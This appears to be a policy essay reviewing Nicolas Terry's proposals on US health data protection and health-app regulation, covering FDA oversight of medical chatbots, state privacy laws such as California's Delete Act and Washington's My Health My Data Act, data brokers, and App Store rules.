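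Suppose a man gives a chatbot access to his medical records, and it tells him that his latest blood test suggests early kidney disease. There is a strong argument that this chatbot is legally a medical device. The FDA judges a product's intended use by its design and the circumstances of its sale as well as by what the seller says, and in the WHOOP letter it gave little weight to disclaimers. The exclusion for healthy-lifestyle software does not cover advice about a disease, and the exclusion for decision support covers software that advises health professionals, whereas here only the patient sees the advice.

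A developer could reply that it sells a general-purpose assistant and that the user raised the medical question. This is a reasonable defense for a chatbot that also writes emails and plans holidays. It is less convincing once the developer has added a feature for importing medical records, since that feature seems meant to help answer questions about the user's health.

Even if a chatbot is a medical device, the FDA may decide not to apply its rules. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* lists wellness chatbots among the products whose status had become unclear, and it treats the FDA's January 2026 guidance as only a partial answer. Foley's *Digital Health Policy* describes that guidance and a companion document on decision support as deliberately relaxing the rules for low-risk products. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative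 AI devices, which did not change the rules.

In the kidney example, privacy and safety are difficult to separate. The chatbot's advice depends on the man's records, so an error or a missing prescription could make the advice dangerous. A privacy rule that limited what the chatbot could collect would protect him if the company were later breached, but it might also keep the chatbot from detecting a drug interaction. HHS oversees the hospital's copy of the record, the FTC oversees the developer's privacy promises, and the FDA oversees the advice if it chooses to. Terry found the FDA "noticeably reticent" about reviewing devices for data protection risks, although it had issued guidance on their security.

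In a 2019 article, Terry argued that regulators should abandon or supplement "device" as the trigger for regulating healthcare AI. He also wanted to replace the choice between "safe" and "unsafe" with a broader inquiry into safety, data protection, transparency and cost-effectiveness. The emphasis could vary by product, with some needing stronger safety protections and others more transparency. He preferred a single AI regulator for all industries to one for health care alone, but he warned that a debate about a "super-regulator" could distract from improving the rules themselves.

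The example supports reviewing data and safety together more clearly than it supports giving both reviews to a single agency. A chatbot could give excellent medical advice and still sell its users' records, and a privacy regulator could deal with that without knowing any medicine. The FDA could also examine how a chatbot obtains and uses records while another agency enforced the rules on selling them. The present system does not ensure that anyone will review both data use and safety before the product goes on sale.

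Chatbots that learn after release add another difficulty. Terry reported in 2019 that the FDA had so far authorized only "locked" algorithms, and that a company that changed one would probably need another review. For algorithms that keep adapting, the agency was considering a different approach that would monitor them more closely throughout the product's life. It had borrowed part of this plan from Pre-Cert, which it later found impractical under existing law.

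Strict review would also have a downside for people who have no good alternative. Terry and Gunter quote a 2017 piece by David Dobbs, who wrote that about one in seven people worldwide was struggling with mental illness at any moment. Thomas Insel, a former director of the National Institute of Mental Health, told Dobbs that hiring more psychiatrists would not reach them all, and Dobbs suggested that smartphones might. Terry made a similar point about poorer countries, where an app may offer care people could not otherwise get. The comparative evidence he wants regulators to consider would help here, because a chatbot that is a poor substitute for a doctor might still be much better than no care.

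## What Terry would change, and what has been tried

Terry wants to expand American law along both of his axes, so that it covers many more companies and products and requires more of them. He calls this the obvious model but thinks it politically unlikely, so he also offers a fallback that deals with the worst problems first.

### A broader and stricter law

Terry looks to the GDPR for breadth, since its key terms, "personal data", "data subject" and "processing", are not tied to any industry. He also looks to it for strictness, pointing to its principles of transparency, purpose limitation and data minimization. Purpose limitation means a business may collect data only for a stated purpose, and data minimization means it may collect no more than that purpose requires. An app that predicts a woman's next period needs the dates of earlier ones, but probably not her location or contacts.

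The closest American law Terry found was California's Consumer Privacy Act of 2018, which took effect in January 2020. It gives consumers rights and imposes duties on businesses in general, and it expressly covers biometric and health insurance information. Californians can learn what data a business holds about them, have it deleted and stop its sale, and the business may not give them worse service for doing so. Terry describes the Act as having less depth than the GDPR because it relies mainly on disclosure and on people using their rights after a business has collected their data.

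The Act also exempts HIPAA entities and human-subjects research data. Terry objects that these exemptions preserve some of the fragmentation that a general law should remove. For example, a woman could make her period-tracking app delete her history, but she could not make her fertility clinic do the same. Deleting the clinic's record might endanger her later care, but that justifies an exception to the deletion right rather than an exemption for the whole clinic.

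Even with this flaw, Terry thought the Act "dramatically increases" protection for users of health apps. His evidence was that Google and other companies had tried to weaken it. Their efforts show that they expected the Act to burden them, but not how much it would help users. He also noted that others saw the Act as a model for the rest of the country. By April 2026, Nahra counted 20 states with comprehensive privacy laws, which apply to much of the health data outside HIPAA.

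Congress has not followed. Terry observed in 2020 that companies had begun to support a federal privacy law, but they wanted one with weaker protections that would override California's. According to Nahra, an important federal proposal on consumer health data appeared in late 2025, but he thought it unlikely to pass and saw little chance of a general privacy law in 2026. Recent proposals for a general law would exempt organizations that HIPAA already covers, repeating the carve-out that Terry criticized in California. Nahra partly blames the health care industry, whose position he sums up as "leave us alone, we have HIPAA".

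### Special rules for health data

Terry's support for a law covering all industries is in tension with some of his earlier work. *Regulatory Disruption and Arbitrage in Health-Care Data Protection* (2017) defended "health-care privacy exceptionalism", the policy of protecting health data more strongly than other data. It proposed keeping HIPAA as the main law for traditional health care and adding new rules for the collection and use of health data elsewhere.

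Terry had already seen a difficulty with this approach in *Data Privacy* (2013), a short summary of an article on big data. He warned that companies could create substitutes for medical records from less protected data, which would end the special status of health information. Like Nahra's doubts about defining health information, this risk supports the all-industry law that Terry favored in 2020.

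The two positions are closer than they look, however. In 2017 Terry also called the rejection of general protection "the fundamental flaw" in American data law, so he was defending the best part of a system he thought badly designed. A country can have both kinds of protection. Nahra notes that the European Union classes health data as "sensitive", a category that also includes trade union membership.

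Washington State's My Health My Data Act, passed in April 2023, resembles Terry's 2017 proposal. It covers data outside HIPAA, defines health data very broadly and requires companies to get specific, opt-in consent (Wyrick Robbins' *First Lawsuit Filed Under Washington's My Health My Data Act*). Washington residents and other people whose health data a company collects in the state can sue over violations (Orrick's *First Lawsuit Filed Under Washington's My Health My Data Act* (2025)). Connecticut and Nevada have passed similar laws without this right to sue.

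The first lawsuit under the Act came almost two years after Washington passed it, though lawyers had expected a wave of cases. In February 2025 a resident sued Amazon over a software development kit that other companies had built into their apps, according to WilmerHale's *First Lawsuit Filed Under Washington's My Health My Data Act* (2025). App users may not know such a kit is there, so the case could show whether private lawsuits work against companies that people never chose to deal with.

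Nahra thinks the Washington law goes too far. If it applied where he works, it would treat his location at his desk as health data, because his office is next to a hospital. There is some reason for this, since location data alone may not distinguish a lawyer from a patient next door. His more serious complaint is that the law makes it harder to find particular kinds of patients for clinical trials, because choosing people by age, sex or race can involve an inference about their health.

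New York's legislature passed a health privacy bill in January 2025. It would have covered anyone physically present in the state and made businesses wait at least 24 hours before asking for consent to collect health data, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Gov. Hochul Vetoes Bill With Health-Data Privacy Restrictions* (2025). Businesses objected that its definitions were too broad, according to Morrison Foerster's *NYHIPA Returns in 2026* (2026), and Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it that December. The bill's sponsors, Krueger and Rosenthal, accused her of putting "Big Tech" first and named women's health apps among the companies that collect and sell people's health data.

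In February 2026 the sponsors introduced a new version without some of the language business groups had opposed (Bloomberg Government's *NY Democrats Push New Health Data Privacy Bill After Hochul Veto* (2026)). The Business Council of New York State opposed this version too, but the bill passed in June by 48 votes to 13 in the Senate and 96 to 45 in the Assembly (O'Donnell Solutions' *2026 End-of-Session Legislative Summary* (2026)). Its status was unclear in early December. The New York Civil Liberties Union still had its petition *Tell Governor Hochul to Sign These Bills* online, but had written it before the November election.

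### Data brokers first

Terry's fallback is to rank problems by the relationship between the consumer and the data custodian (whoever holds the data). He would start where there is no relationship, because the consumer then cannot negotiate or refuse. Data brokers are his main example. Consumers cannot read the privacy policy of a broker they have never heard of, or switch to its competitor.

In 2020, Terry found only one meaningful data broker law besides the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 2018 Vermont statute. It required brokers to register with the state and disclose whether they let people opt out. More than 120 had registered. A register helps people find brokers, but the law did not require brokers to offer an opt-out.

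California has since gone much further. Its 2018 deletion right was almost useless against brokers because people seldom knew which ones had their data, as Privacy Rights Clearinghouse points out in *Deletion Obligations Under DROP Are Here*. Under the state's Delete Act, a resident can now send one request to more than 600 brokers through an online system called DROP. The state's privacy agency opened it on January 1, 2026 (CalPrivacy, *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?*, 2026), and brokers had to begin processing requests on August 1. A broker that acquires the person's data again must delete it again and may not sell new information about them. A broker can refuse a request if a legal exemption applies, but it must report the refusal to the agency and cite the exemption.

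Brokers must also disclose in a public register whether they collect reproductive health data and whether they have shared or sold data to law enforcement or to developers of generative AI. They face a fine of $200 for each day an entry is wrong, even if the error is unintentional, according to CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026).

One limit of the Delete Act is that people have to ask for their data to be deleted. About 450,000 people, little more than 1 percent of California's population, had done so by August, according to Manatt's *California's First-of-Its-Kind Data Deletion Platform Goes Live*. A rule against collecting the data would also protect people who don't ask.

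The second is compliance. A 2026 study of 522 registered brokers found that only 9.2 percent fully met the state's transparency rules, according to the news site TechInformed. The researchers also audited how 250 brokers handled requests sent to them directly, and found that 43 percent made it impossible for people to use all their rights. DROP avoids some of these obstacles by replacing the brokers' own forms. But only about 30 percent of brokers were processing its requests in the first week, according to the compliance company Clym, citing a report by a privacy professionals' association.

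The penalties give brokers a good reason to improve. The fine for ignoring requests is $200 per day for each consumer, so a broker that ignored 1,000 people for 30 days could owe $6 million. CalPrivacy's actual fines can be much smaller, and one Virginia broker agreed to pay $36,400 for registering late (Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers*). Independent audits begin in 2028.

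Brokers get some of their data from companies that deal with consumers directly, so a regulator could instead restrict those companies to cut off the supply. This would protect consumers better if the restrictions were strict and universal. Without such restrictions, Terry's priority is sensible, because a single broker may combine data from many apps and shops.

### Apps that people choose

A woman who downloads a period-tracking app has a direct relationship with its developer, and in principle she can choose the app that treats her data best. Terry thinks it is rational to expect users to choose this way. He thinks Apple is betting that they will, with features such as an email relay that hides a user's address from other companies.

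Terry found that few developers tried to distinguish themselves by protecting data. The leading period-tracking apps, for example, sold deidentified data. Euki was an exception, but it comes from a nonprofit, Women Help Women. It keeps data on the user's phone, which is stronger than a privacy promise because a developer that never receives period dates cannot sell them, lose them in a breach or give them to an investigator.

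One explanation for the shortage of private apps is that users would rather have free ones. Terry accepts that some would, though he suspects they don't realize how serious the tradeoff is. Users also have trouble telling which apps are private. A customer who had compared privacy policies carefully could still have chosen GoodRx, which the FTC accused of breaking its promises. The shortage is therefore poor evidence that people don't want private apps, and better evidence that markets protect people badly even when they deal directly with the company. Terry therefore wants some regulation here too.

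Terry calls notice and consent "bankrupt" and its protection "at best illusory". He would replace it with a right to deletion like California's, and he thinks regulators should consider some data minimization. (In the article he writes of consigning "notice and comment" to history, evidently a slip, since that phrase refers to how agencies make rules.)

A right to deletion would let the woman erase years of entries when she stopped using the app, but it might not reach copies the developer had already sold. Data minimization would help more because the developer would collect less data in the first place. Neither remedy clearly stops the sales Terry describes, since privacy laws often exempt deidentified data. In 2017 he warned that buyers might reidentify people by combining this data with other sources. The risk is small for an average of 10,000 users, but greater if an employer receives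 figures about a few dozen of its staff.

### App stores, ethics boards and doctors

Between these two extremes, Terry hopes that a powerful or responsible intermediary can protect the consumer. App stores are the most powerful, since they can keep an app off people's phones. By 2020, Apple had barred developers from using health and fitness data for advertising or most other data mining. But Terry reports that leading period-tracking apps were selling data to marketing companies, so either Apple's rule allowed these sales or Apple failed to stop them.

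Apple revised its App Store rules in November 2025. Developers already had to disclose when they shared personal data with third parties and get users' consent. The new version specifically includes "third-party AI" and requires "explicit permission", Cult of Mac reported. Apple may remove an app that shares data without consent, according to *Apple updates App Store rules on data use, age-gating, external software* (Sifaoui, 2025).

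The change quickly affected Ash, a mental health chatbot made by the startup Slingshot AI. Its privacy policy had mentioned outside partners without naming companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic. In early 2026 Slingshot added a notice that names them, states that they will not store users' messages or train on them, and asks the user to check a box (Healthcare Brew). Users learned something useful without new legislation. But this is still a clearer form of notice and consent, since anyone who wants help from Ash must accept the arrangement or go elsewhere.

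Apple's *App Review Guidelines* (2025) also make developers responsible for advertising networks, analytics services and other companies' code in their apps. This rule is sensible for cases like Premom's. But Apple decides how strictly to enforce its rules, and the rules do not cover chatbots that people use on a website.

Institutional review boards, the traditional kind of ethics board, approve research on human subjects. Apple requires such a review for studies that use its ResearchKit software, but Terry expects most citizen research to go ahead without one. He thinks that an internal ethics board can make a company's promises more credible, but that a failed board makes them less credible. He cites Google, which canceled its AI ethics board in 2019 after an outcry.

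A doctor could help by recommending Euki to a patient who wants to track her periods. But in 2020 Terry still saw the risk of liability as an obstacle, and a doctor can avoid that risk by recommending nothing. Most doctors also have no way to check where an app sends its data, so their recommendations may rest on the developer's claims.

### The missing safety remedy

These proposals do little for product safety. If a period-tracking app wrongly predicts that a woman is not fertile, she may become pregnant unintentionally. Keeping her data on her phone, giving her deletion rights or registering data brokers would not correct the prediction. Terry saw legislative interest in extending data protection but none in device safety. He mentions that intermediaries might help with both, but nearly all his specific proposals are about data.

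Germany offers one way to deal with both. Gerke (2021), in *Digital Health*, describes a German law that entitles insured people to coverage for certain health apps if the apps meet standards for safety, quality, data protection and positive effects on care. This gives developers a financial reason to produce the evidence of effectiveness that Terry wants. The approach would be harder to copy in the United States, where a developer might have to satisfy many insurers with different standards. It would also do little about free apps whose developers have no interest in insurance payments, including those that make money from data.
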